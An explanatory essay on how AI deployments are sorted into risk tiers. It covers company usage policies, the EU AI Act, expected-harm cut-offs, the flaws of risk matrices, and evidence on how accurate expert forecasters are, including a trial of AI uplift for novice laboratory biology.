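# Expert judgement in sorting AI deployments into risk tiers

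## What risk tiers do and why they depend on judgement

Developers of artificial intelligence, the companies that use it and the governments that regulate it all sort AI systems into risk tiers. A risk tier is a category of expected harm, fixed in advance, that determines which tests, safeguards or approvals apply. For example, a company might use the same language model to draft advertisements, screen job applicants and answer messages from people in distress on a support line. Hardly anyone would want the same checks on all three uses, so somebody has to decide which one needs the strictest checks, and on what evidence.

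The published answers agree on marketing and recruitment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets rules for customers of its Claude models, classes screening or ranking candidates as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it, and the applicant must be told that AI played a part. These requirements don't apply to business operations that neither advise nor decide about a particular individual, which include most marketing copy. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in employment or medicine without human review. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It classes a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters as high-risk, but not one that places employer-brand advertisements.

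The support line is harder to classify. Anthropic counts assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition as high-risk, and exempts wellness content such as education about sleep and stress. The European Commission classes a chatbot as high-risk if it sorts contacts with emergency mental health services by urgency. But many people in distress use a general assistant instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide maintained by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, an assistant in that role may be banned, high-risk, or only required to disclose that it is a machine. The answer depends largely on whether its maker intended a medical purpose, and the Institute concedes that it may be difficult to distinguish managing depression from supporting "well-being". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its *Risk levels* page that customer service chatbots, which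 people in distress also write to, are among the applications that face few rules or none.

Company staff and public officials drew all these lines, largely by reasoning about what could go wrong. Anthropic's stated criterion is an effect on somebody's health, legal rights, finances, livelihood or access to housing, education or essential services, but it publishes no rates of harm for the eleven areas on its list. Anthropic has also moved the line. An earlier update applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses, whereas the current policy applies them to anyone who uses the products to make such a recommendation. A recruiter's screening tool could therefore have changed tier between the two versions without any change to its code.

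### Risk, and the four things people sort

Risk in this field means the probability of a harm together with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). Multiplying the two gives expected harm. A 50% chance of injuring 20 people and a 0.1% chance of injuring 10,000 both come to ten expected injuries, though few people would be indifferent between them. This is one reason to keep the two numbers separate, on a grid of likelihood against severity with some regions marked acceptable and others not. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, gives an example in which an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable.

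People assign risk tiers to models, use cases, users and deployments. A model is the trained system before anyone has decided what it is for. Its developer's staff usually assign its tier, mostly by testing whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. A use case is the purpose a system serves, such as screening job applicants, whichever model is used. Regulators and developers write the lists of high-risk purposes, and the organisation that builds or runs a system generally decides for itself whether its purpose is on the list. The company that sells access normally sorts users into tiers. For example, Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program through which people doing security work can apply for adjusted safeguards. A deployment is a particular AI system, with its safeguards, made available to particular users for particular purposes. The organisation running it usually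 assigns the tier.

Strictly speaking, only a deployment has a risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what people do with the model and how vulnerable their targets are. Assigning a tier to a model or a use case is therefore a shortcut that fixes one of these factors and requires a guess about the others. Such shortcuts can be sensible. The law described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing uses two, regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. They can also mislead. Ranking candidates for a recruiter and ranking vacancies for a jobseeker are nearly the same computation, but the Commission treats only the recruiter's tool as high-risk. When OpenAI considers an exception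 to its rules, it weighs the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments together, which amounts to tiering a deployment.

### From a judgement to a safeguard

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) shows how a single judgement can decide a tier. It sets rules for classifying an organisation's own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Each agent is scored on twelve core dimensions of risk, and it is low-risk only if every dimension scores 1. An agent that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on the twelfth averages about 1.2, but the rule keeps it out of the low tier so that averaging cannot hide the one high score. This also makes the tier sensitive to small differences in judgement. An assessor's choice between a 1 and a 2 on one dimension can move the whole deployment up a tier. It can also raise the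 tier applied to other agents, because a system of several agents takes the highest tier found among them.

The tier then determines the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A regulator can mandate particular measures for everything in a tier, whatever they cost, or the developer can choose measures from a menu, as long as they bring the estimated risk down to a socially acceptable level. The menu gives developers a reason to find cheaper safeguards, but it requires a further judgement, because someone has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Their example is a technique for making a model refuse harmful requests, which cuts the relevant risk by 10% and costs $500,000. They say they picked both numbers arbitrarily.

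A deployment can be misclassified in two ways. A missed high-risk case is placed in a low tier when it belonged in a high one. If this happens to the screening tool, no qualified person has to review its rejections, and applicants need not be told that software was involved. An over-classified case is the reverse, and it is expensive under the AI Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider must manage the risks of that specific product, write detailed technical documentation, assess and declare conformity with the rules, affix the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database. For the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, these duties begin on 2 December 2027. Over-classification also takes up reviewers' time, and a month spent on a harmless tool is lost to the review of dangerous ones. Some organisations will drop the tool or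 restrict it until it is little use, so that a person looking for support at night gets a refusal.

The losses from the two kinds of error determine a cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that a deployment does serious harm without the extra safeguards, *M* the loss from missing a harmful case and *O* the loss from over-classifying a harmless one. If the safeguards work, the expected loss is *pM* in the low tier and (1 − *p*)*O* in the high tier, so the high tier is better whenever *p* is greater than *O*/(*O* + *M*). If *M* is nine times *O*, the cut-off is 10%.

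That 10% cut-off is only as good as the ratio behind it, which is a value judgement about whose losses count for how much. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk levels a political question, which in 2025 was being left to the leading AI companies. They also want a safety buffer below each cut-off, so that borderline cases go into the higher tier. They would make the buffer wider where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers. With a buffer of five percentage points, for example, a deployment estimated at 8% would go into the high tier even though the nominal cut-off is 10%.

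### Why records of harm seldom settle the matter

The discussion above assumes that *p* is known. An insurer would estimate it from past claims. An AI company should do the same where similar systems have run for years and someone has counted the failures, but it usually has no such record.

Because severe harms are rare, a clean record proves less than it seems to. A company that has run 300 similar deployments without a serious incident can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1% (the general rule is three divided by the number of trials). If the harm is a death, 1% is far too high to accept. The problem is more extreme in aviation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) cites requirements there for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by record alone would take about three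 billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers of physical systems can instead estimate a system's failure rate by combining the failure rates of its parts. This method is mostly unavailable for neural networks, because they can't be divided into components with known failure rates.

For rare or novel harms, Wisakanto and colleagues propose structured estimation in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. This seems right, though it has a drawback they point out elsewhere, when they fault developers' safety frameworks for reducing many-sided risks to a few coarse categories.

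AI systems also change faster than incident records build up. Wisakanto and colleagues note that AI reached human-level scores on new tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, within months of their release. A deployment's risk can rise even if the model doesn't change, which makes the old incident count out of date. Caputo and colleagues give the examples of a skilled malicious group appearing or somebody discovering a new way to bypass existing models' refusals, and they recommend sorting systems again after release when such things happen.

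Many incidents are never recorded. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who worried that developers publicise successes but not failures, and that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage. Incident reports often lack detail about the tools involved. The common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI contributed, even where other sources confirm that it did. The problem is probably worse in recruitment, because applicants who do not know that a model ranked their CVs cannot report it.

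Tests of the model fill part of the gap. They are good at showing that a capability exists, but they show little about how often people will use it to do damage or how bad the damage would be. If testers fail to bring out a capability, the model may still have it.

Jackson and colleagues treat expert judgement as a third kind of evidence, beside tests and incident history, and point to its use in nuclear safety and terrorism studies. They acknowledge that it takes time and money, is open to mental biases, and usually needs an experienced facilitator. They also note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data. This is the most awkward weakness, because judgement is most needed where such data is missing.

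Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting estimates, with their uncertainty, from people. A current example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give private estimates over repeated rounds, with anonymous feedback between them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions. Two years in a role is a reasonable entry requirement, but it does not show that anyone's estimates are accurate. Participants rated only the domains they knew, which left between 34 and 163 people per domain. The organisers piloted the questions and found that existing estimates of current damage were already above the $10 billion floor they had set for a "catastrophic" financial loss.

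### Two ways of being right

Accuracy has two parts that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. If a person is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Discrimination, which here has nothing to do with unfair treatment, is the ability to rank cases that turn out harmful above cases that do not. A person can have either without the other. To illustrate, suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, each estimate the chance that each of four deployments will cause serious harm within a year.

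| Deployment | Serious harm? | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant screening | Yes | 50% | 8% |
| Distress line | Yes | 50% | 8% |
| Marketing copy | No | 50% | 2% |
| Invoice sorting | No | 50% | 2% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because she gave each of four deployments a 50% chance of causing harm and two of them did. Her forecasts are useless for sorting, though, since she gave the distress line and the invoices the same number. Ben ranked both harmful deployments above both harmless ones, which is perfect discrimination, but his forecasts were too low. They add up to an expected total of 0.2 harmful deployments, and there were two.

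With the cut-off at 10%, Ana's forecasts put all four deployments in the high tier, which over-classifies two of them. Ben's put all four in the low tier and miss both harmful cases. By the nine-to-one ratio, Ben's errors are much worse, but his forecasts are more useful. An organiser who knew that Ben always guesses low could move the cut-off to 5% and sort every case correctly, whereas no cut-off can separate Ana's four identical numbers. To learn that Ben guesses low, the organiser would need many more than four past forecasts with known results.

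## Defining the tiers and writing answerable questions

Ana and Ben could be scored only because each deployment ended the year with a yes or no under "Serious harm?". In practice, somebody has to decide what counts as a yes before the year begins. The question "Is this high risk?" leaves that open, so two assessors can give opposite answers, watch the same events and both still believe they were right. A checkable question specifies an event, the date by which it will or won't have happened, and who will check.

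Suppose a public benefits office wants a language model to draft decisions on housing claims, with a caseworker checking each draft before it goes out. The office must make six choices before anyone can sensibly estimate the risk.

### Six choices behind a checkable question

The first step is to define what is being assessed, because "the model" might mean a single build or a whole product line, and the supplier may change versions twice a year. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record the exact version, any fine-tuning, and how many later versions the assessment is supposed to cover. Assessors also record their assumptions about the system's surroundings, such as whether it can reach the internet. An estimate for a version without internet access is of little use to the office in judging the next version if that one has a search tool.

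The office also needs to name a harm that an outsider could recognise. "Serious harm to claimants" is too vague. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, adapted severity levels from Britain's National Health Service that are much easier to check. A low-severity injury lengthens a hospital stay by one to three days, and a high-severity one by more than 15. The office could count wrong refusals that reach the claimant, but leaks of private data would need a separate question.

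The period a question covers changes the answer more than people expect. A 10% chance of an event in one year becomes about 41% over five, if the years are independent and conditions stay the same. With AI, conditions usually change, which is a reason to keep the period short and repeat the question.

The number of users has a similar effect. If one decision in 10,000 leads to an eviction, a pilot with 100 claims will almost certainly lead to none, while an office that decides 40,000 claims a year will lead to about four a year on average. People can easily confuse a chance per decision with a chance per year. Wisakanto and colleagues define their likelihood levels over the whole assessment period, but explain them as chances per attempt. Their reference examples include both the chance that a baseball player hits a home run in one at-bat and the chance that a person is struck by lightning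 in a given year.

Caseworkers also refuse people wrongly, so the office must decide whether to compare the model's wrongful refusals with theirs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes baseline risk, which exists without AI, from marginal risk, which AI adds. The office needs the marginal figure to decide whether to adopt the model, and the total to decide how many appeals staff to hire.

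Last, the question must state which safeguards to assume, because the tier itself determines which safeguards are required. Suppose the office puts the model in the low tier because a caseworker checks every draft. If the low tier doesn't require that check, the office can stop the checks and keep the low tier. One solution is to ask the question twice, once with the safeguards the tier would impose and once without them. Caputo and colleagues warn that if an attacker could remove the safeguards, a very capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier regardless of what its developer has added.

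The office's question might now read: "How many wrong refusals, as counted by an independent audit, will claimants receive from version 2.1 of the drafting system between 1 January and 31 December, with a caseworker checking every draft?" The wording is clumsy, but the audit can show whether an expert's answer was wrong.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

How many wrong refusals there will be is a question of fact, but knowing a lot about language models doesn't help to decide whether 500 a year is acceptable, because that is a question of value.

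Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that the usual three questions about risk (what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be) need a fourth, which is how the decision maker feels about the likely outcomes. In Wall's example, a simulation produces a range of possible costs from earthquakes over the next 20 years if nobody takes precautions. A decision maker who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, while one whose threshold is about 28 units finds no significant risk in the same range. Both judgements are consistent with the simulation, so the geologists and engineers who built it have no reason to correct either.

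Different people should therefore answer different parts of the question. For the benefits office, the staff who test the model can estimate how often its drafts are wrong, and supervisors have some idea of how often caseworkers catch a bad draft. Claimants and housing advisers know how a refusal affects a household. Whoever answers to the public should set the acceptable number. Caputo and colleagues want public deliberation and governments to set the acceptable risk for advanced AI, partly because competition tempts companies to skimp on safety. They suggest surveying the people affected, or inferring their tolerance from the risks they already accept. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar division of labour, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the risk model, and regulators compare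 the result with a threshold set in advance.

Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures is a threshold of this kind. Murray and colleagues put it at one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can calculate whether a design meets the limit, but not whether the limit is right.

The separation is never complete. On the severity scale that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, 20 deaths and $200 million of damage fall at the bottom of the same band, which implies an exchange rate of $10 million a life. An assessor who uses the scale accepts that rate, probably without noticing. A good scale would make the rate explicit so that someone with the authority to change it could do so.

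### The Oxford proposal

Caputo and colleagues wrote their June 2025 memo after the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened a meeting to work towards a common standard for tiers. They propose sorting systems by expected harm into tiers with names something like "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each defined numerically where possible. The safeguards for each tier would exist before any system is assigned to it, and if none of them reduces a system's risk to an acceptable level, the developer shouldn't deploy it. Setting the tiers and safeguards in advance is attractive because it is much harder to be strict about a limit once a finished product is ready for release.

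They would also set times for reassessment. Before training starts, the developer forecasts the system's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, and assigns a provisional tier. That tier already requires precautions, such as protecting the model against theft during training. Further tests follow at checkpoints during training, at the end of the main training run, and after the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A benefits office doesn't train models, but it could similarly reassess a system before buying it, after a pilot and whenever the version changes.

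Caputo and colleagues think tiers for cybersecurity can usefully be defined with numbers, because the field has a long record to serve as a baseline, existing channels for reporting incidents, and a likelihood that small harms will show up before large ones. They would use scenarios for loss of control over an AI system, where the possible outcomes vary too widely, and for damage to fundamental rights, which seems to them inherently hard to quantify. The complete scenario defines the top tier, and parts of it define the lower ones. If even scenarios are impossible, they would fall back on capability tests.

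This approach is sensible, but it leaves open how wide the error bars must be before an assessor gives up on numbers, and a developer who dislikes a number will tend to find them too wide. The scenario tiers could also come too late if a system moves up only once part of the harm has appeared. Writing early signs into the scenario would help. A scenario without numbers can still be checkable, for instance "a court finds that the office unlawfully refused claimants because of their ethnicity".

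### Building an estimate from its parts

Where numbers are possible, someone still has to produce them. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management group, published a six-step method for doing so. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The method begins with a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations, so the method covers only those that are plausible, have happened often, or would gain most from AI.

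The second step breaks the scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through every stage, and how much damage a success does. Multiplying these gives the expected harm per year. Dividing the scenario finely makes the questions easier to answer and shows which stage matters most. But a list of stages will miss some routes to the same result, which an expert would have allowed for if asked about the whole, and experts may picture different attacks when they estimate the pieces. As a working rule, Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert can estimate each piece, and stop where data exist for the whole but not for its parts.

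Third, they estimate every factor as if attackers had no AI, mainly from historical rates and incident reports, and have a specialist review the figures. To test this review, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasoning for them. The expert objected to all three, but a test with one reviewer and three planted errors is only weak evidence about reviewers in general.

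The fourth step is to choose indicators, meaning things one can measure about an AI system that bear on a factor. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work on any model. Studies of uplift (how much better people do a task with AI than without it) would be more informative, but they cost more and go out of date with each new model. Benchmarks also go out of date, because once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores are too similar to tell them apart.

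Experts then link the indicators to the factors. An expert might hear that a model reliably (more than nine times in ten) solves coding tasks up to a certain difficulty and fails at harder ones, and then estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could write a given kind of malware. The expert does this for about five levels of difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The answers form a curve from test scores to risk, which can be used to estimate a new model's risk from its test score alone. The cyber experts who took part could need up to a month, working part-time, for a single scenario.

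In the last step, a computer combines the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so that it doesn't mix incompatible views of the attack. The output is a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion of damage a year".

The method has serious gaps. Murray and colleagues expect it to understate harms whose worst cases are far worse than the average, and they do not claim it works for bias or effects on employment. They also ignore some connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often. Above all, evidence from real attacks has not yet confirmed the estimates. Their best argument for using numbers is that evidence could prove them wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold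 rise in damage and the damage stays the same, its makers have to explain why, whereas almost any outcome would fit a prediction of "significant" harm.

With little extra effort, the organiser could also ask the same experts to estimate the total directly. If they agree on every factor but not on the total, they probably disagree with how the organiser combined the factors, which examining the individual factors more carefully would not reveal.

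### A worked example: wrong benefit refusals

The same multiplication also works for the benefits office. Exposure is the number of decisions, the error rate is the share of all drafts that wrongly refuse a claim, and the chance of detection is the share of those wrongful refusals that the caseworker's check catches. All the numbers are invented.

| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 40,000 | 40,000 |
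| Wrong refusals in drafts | 3% | 2% |
| Chance that the check catches one | 60% | 60% |
| Loss per wrong refusal sent | $900 | $900 |
| Expected loss a year | $432,000 | $288,000 |

With the model, 1,200 drafts are wrong and the caseworker's check misses 480 of them. At $900 each, the expected loss is $432,000 a year. If the high tier starts at $500,000 a year, the deployment is in the low tier. Changing the question changes the answer, even when everyone agrees on the facts. If the question leaves out the caseworker's check, the loss is $1.08 million and the deployment is in the high tier. If it covers only the loss the model adds to what people's errors already caused, the answer is $144,000.

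The office could measure some of these factors instead of asking for opinions. It could run the model on old claims with known correct outcomes, and put deliberate mistakes in the drafts to see how many the caseworkers catch. Experts would still have to judge the rest, such as whether caseworkers will be as alert after six months of mostly correct drafts.

The range around each best guess also affects the estimate. Suppose the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, and the share of errors that the check misses anywhere from 20% to 70%. One of the formulas that Murray and colleagues use for an average counts the best guess four times and each extreme once. It gives an average error rate of 3.2% and an average missed share of 42%, for an expected loss of $475,000. This is higher than the loss calculated from the best guesses alone because both ranges extend further above the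 best guess than below it. The loss would be $72,000 if both values were at their lowest and $1.5 million if both were at their highest.

The answer can also change when factors are related. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive in the quiet half of the year, when the check misses 20% of errors, and 30,000 in the busy half, when hurried caseworkers miss 60%. A supervisor who averages the two halves will report 40%, as in the table. But the office will send out 60 wrong refusals in the quiet half and 540 in the busy half, for a total loss of $540,000, which is over the threshold.

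An audit at the end of the year would expose an estimate that was three times too low, but it couldn't settle whether the true loss was above or below $500,000. If the auditor re-decides a random 2,000 cases and the estimate of 480 wrong refusals was right, about 24 should turn up, but chance alone could easily make it 15 or 34. Scaled up, those counts give a loss of between $270,000 and $610,000.

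### Words, bands and matrices

Most organisations don't do any of this. They ask whether harm is "unlikely", "possible" or "likely", and look the answer up in a table.

Words like these are quick to use but hard to define precisely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from the main safety standard for cars. One level of exposure to a hazard covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers situations that occur once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that occurs six times a year could fit either level. The choice can matter because moving a borderline case from the strictest safety class to the next one down can halve the cost of development. Labels can mislead even when they are defined numerically. In the scheme that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted, "high frequency" means a rate between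 1% and 10%, which many people would call unlikely.

Plain percentages avoid the ambiguity, but people handle small ones badly. Wall reports that they tend to treat anything below about 5% as zero, but most of the interesting cut-offs for severe harm are in that range. Wisakanto and colleagues favour a compromise, using broad bands that each span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and come with everyday examples for comparison. The examples need checking, because one puts throwing a double six three times in a row in that band, when the chance is about 1 in 47,000, two bands lower.

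The usual table is a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a risk level or colour in each cell. Governments use risk matrices for major decisions. Touzet and colleagues note that Britain's National Risk Register uses one to compare pandemics with cyberattacks.

The standard critique of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Matrices give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and different users can rate the same risk in opposite ways. The categories are also a poor guide to where to spend money on safety. Worst of all, a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. Krisper retells an example in which one pipe leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another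 leaks ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the weekly leak gets the higher rating, although the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Suppose that frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, that any score above 0.5 counts as high, and that the two scores always add up to 0.75. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both is rated "low" because neither score is high, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated "medium" because its frequency is high, but its risk is only 0.065. Every "medium" hazard here has a lower risk than every "low" one, so tossing a coin would give better priorities. Vatanpour and colleagues expect frequency to fall as severity rises in many real cases, because safety work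 has made the worst accidents rare.

Many organisations number the levels of likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Krisper objects that these numbers only show an order, like places in a race, and that multiplying them is meaningless. The choice of numbers can also change which hazard ranks higher. A hazard with the lowest likelihood and highest severity scores 1 × 5 = 5, while one with the second-lowest likelihood and middle severity scores 2 × 3 = 6. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, which is also common, the scores become 1 × 16 = 16 and 2 × 4 = 8, and the order reverses.

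Risk matrices made for AI can also rank a smaller expected harm above a larger one. In Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix, a 1 in 50 chance of 25 deaths (half an expected death) gets risk level 5, while a chance of just under 1 in 10,000 of three million deaths (nearly 300 expected deaths) gets level 4. These cases sit at opposite ends of wide bands, and the matrix will do better on most pairs. But an assessor who saw only these two levels would first address the risk with far fewer expected deaths.

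Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics and point to how people use matrices. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says that they produce timely results in a workshop and that the discussion they prompt is sometimes worth more than the rating. Some evidence also suggests that the worst defect, rating a smaller risk above a larger one, is less common than the theory implies. Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can carry, using Canadian data in which severity and frequency did have a strong negative correlation. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, as Cox would have predicted. But the infections rated "medium" were larger risks than those rated "low", and the researchers got a reversal only by adding made-up data points from a curve they had fitted. They conclude that a matrix should inform a decision but not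 drive it.

The other reply is that people give too much weight to a figure that looks precise. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, warn of this themselves, and they don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones. "$432,000" looks like something the benefits office knows, but the office got it by multiplying two guesses.

That is a good argument for reporting ranges but a weak one for using matrices, since a coloured cell doesn't show any of the uncertainty. A matrix is probably good enough for deployments that are clearly trivial or clearly not. Near a cut-off, the office should work out the factors and take the range into account. Its average of $475,000 is so uncertain and so close to the cut-off that the safety buffer Caputo and colleagues recommend would put the drafting system in the high tier.

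## Choosing the judges: self-rated knowledge, credentials and measured accuracy

The benefits office's estimate depended on guesses about how often the model wrongly refuses a claim and how often the caseworker misses the mistake. To find people to make such guesses, an organiser in a hurry will usually ask who knows the subject, or invite those with the longest service and the best qualifications. The Delphi study of 272 experts combined these approaches by setting a minimum of experience and having participants rate only the domains they knew.

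Both habits assume that knowledge makes estimates more accurate, and that either the person who has it or their colleagues can recognise it. Researchers can test these assumptions by asking experts questions with known answers. Few have, and the most useful evidence for AI risk comes from biology.

### Reputation and accuracy in six workshops

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people who worked in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and conservation. Their experience ranged from almost none to 50 years. After brief introductions, participants privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer questions about the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten factual questions, which the organisers had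 taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. After seeing and discussing the group's answers, they answered again in private.

People rated themselves much as their colleagues rated them, with a correlation of 0.85 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations were still 0.68 and 0.85 in two workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Participants seem to have judged largely by years of experience, which correlated with colleagues' ratings at between 0.49 and 0.84. So if the benefits office asks a meeting to name its best judge, it will probably get a quick and nearly unanimous answer.

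The workshops give little reason to trust that answer. The table shows how colleagues' ratings of a person correlated with that person's error, meaning the distance between their best guess and the truth. A negative correlation means that people with higher ratings tended to come closer to the truth.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
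| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the 12 correlations is statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced any one of them. But the groups were too small to show that reputation is worthless. With 20 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about three times in four. Five to ten questions also measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which pulls the correlations towards zero.

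Nine of the 12 correlations are negative. Pooled across the six groups, with larger groups weighted more heavily, the correlation is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it, both just short of statistical significance. Reputation is therefore probably informative about accuracy, but only slightly, since a correlation of this size accounts for less than 4% of the variance in accuracy between people.

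The evidence against self-ratings is less direct, because Burgman and colleagues do not give a correlation between self-ratings and accuracy. People rate themselves much as their colleagues rate them, and colleagues' ratings hardly track accuracy, so self-ratings probably hardly track it either. That inference is reasonable but not certain. If self-ratings correlate at 0.85 with colleagues' ratings, and colleagues' ratings correlate at −0.19 with error, the correlation between self-ratings and error could mathematically be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.36. For self-ratings to be much better than reputation, people would have to know something about their own accuracy that their colleagues had missed. Some may, but an organiser shouldn't count on it.

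In all six workshops, individuals' average accuracy improved substantially after discussion, and the group's average answer was usually about as good as the best-regarded person's, or better. The exception was the risk analysis workshop, where the best-regarded person came second out of 20 and slightly beat the group. The comparison slightly favours the groups, because it uses the best-regarded people's answers from before the discussion and the groups' answers from after it. Several of the most experienced frog biologists improved a great deal after hearing other people's reasoning, which is why the correlation for that workshop changed so much. With 13 people this may be luck, but experience might help people more in using a discussion than in making a first guess.

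Every workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that "the only way to identify them is to test participants".

Burgman and colleagues point to feedback to explain why decades of experience help so little. Weather forecasters do improve with experience, but they learn within days whether they were right, and everyone knows whose forecast it was. A caseworker who lets a wrong refusal through may never hear of it, because many claimants don't appeal. Over twenty years, such a caseworker learns a lot about housing law but much less about how often the check fails.

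Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do, so this evidence is not a reason to ask people at random. But reputation does not identify the best judge among people who all have some relevant background.

### Seventy-seven forecasts of one laboratory trial

A trial in the summer of 2025 provided a test closer to AI risk than questions about weeds and quarantine. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran it to find out whether language models help beginners with practical laboratory biology. Developers care about this kind of uplift because a model that gives untrained people a lot of practical help could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so it might belong in a higher tier.

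In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of the time, with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%).

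Active Site concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with counts this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result. The trial therefore can't settle whether the models helped. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues' later analysis of all the tasks together suggests that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is more informative about how rarely beginners succeed at the whole sequence. The true rate was probably between 2% and 15% with the internet and between 1% and 13% with models.

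The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 77 people to forecast wet lab skill uplift before anyone knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | Internet and models |
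|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All the medians were too high, clearly so for people with models. Even the superforecasters' 16% was too high to be explained by chance.

The trial's organisers predicted the results less accurately than the panel did, even though they had consulted experts and tried out the tasks beforehand. They chose the sample size by assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers' overoptimism is part of the reason nobody knows whether the models helped.

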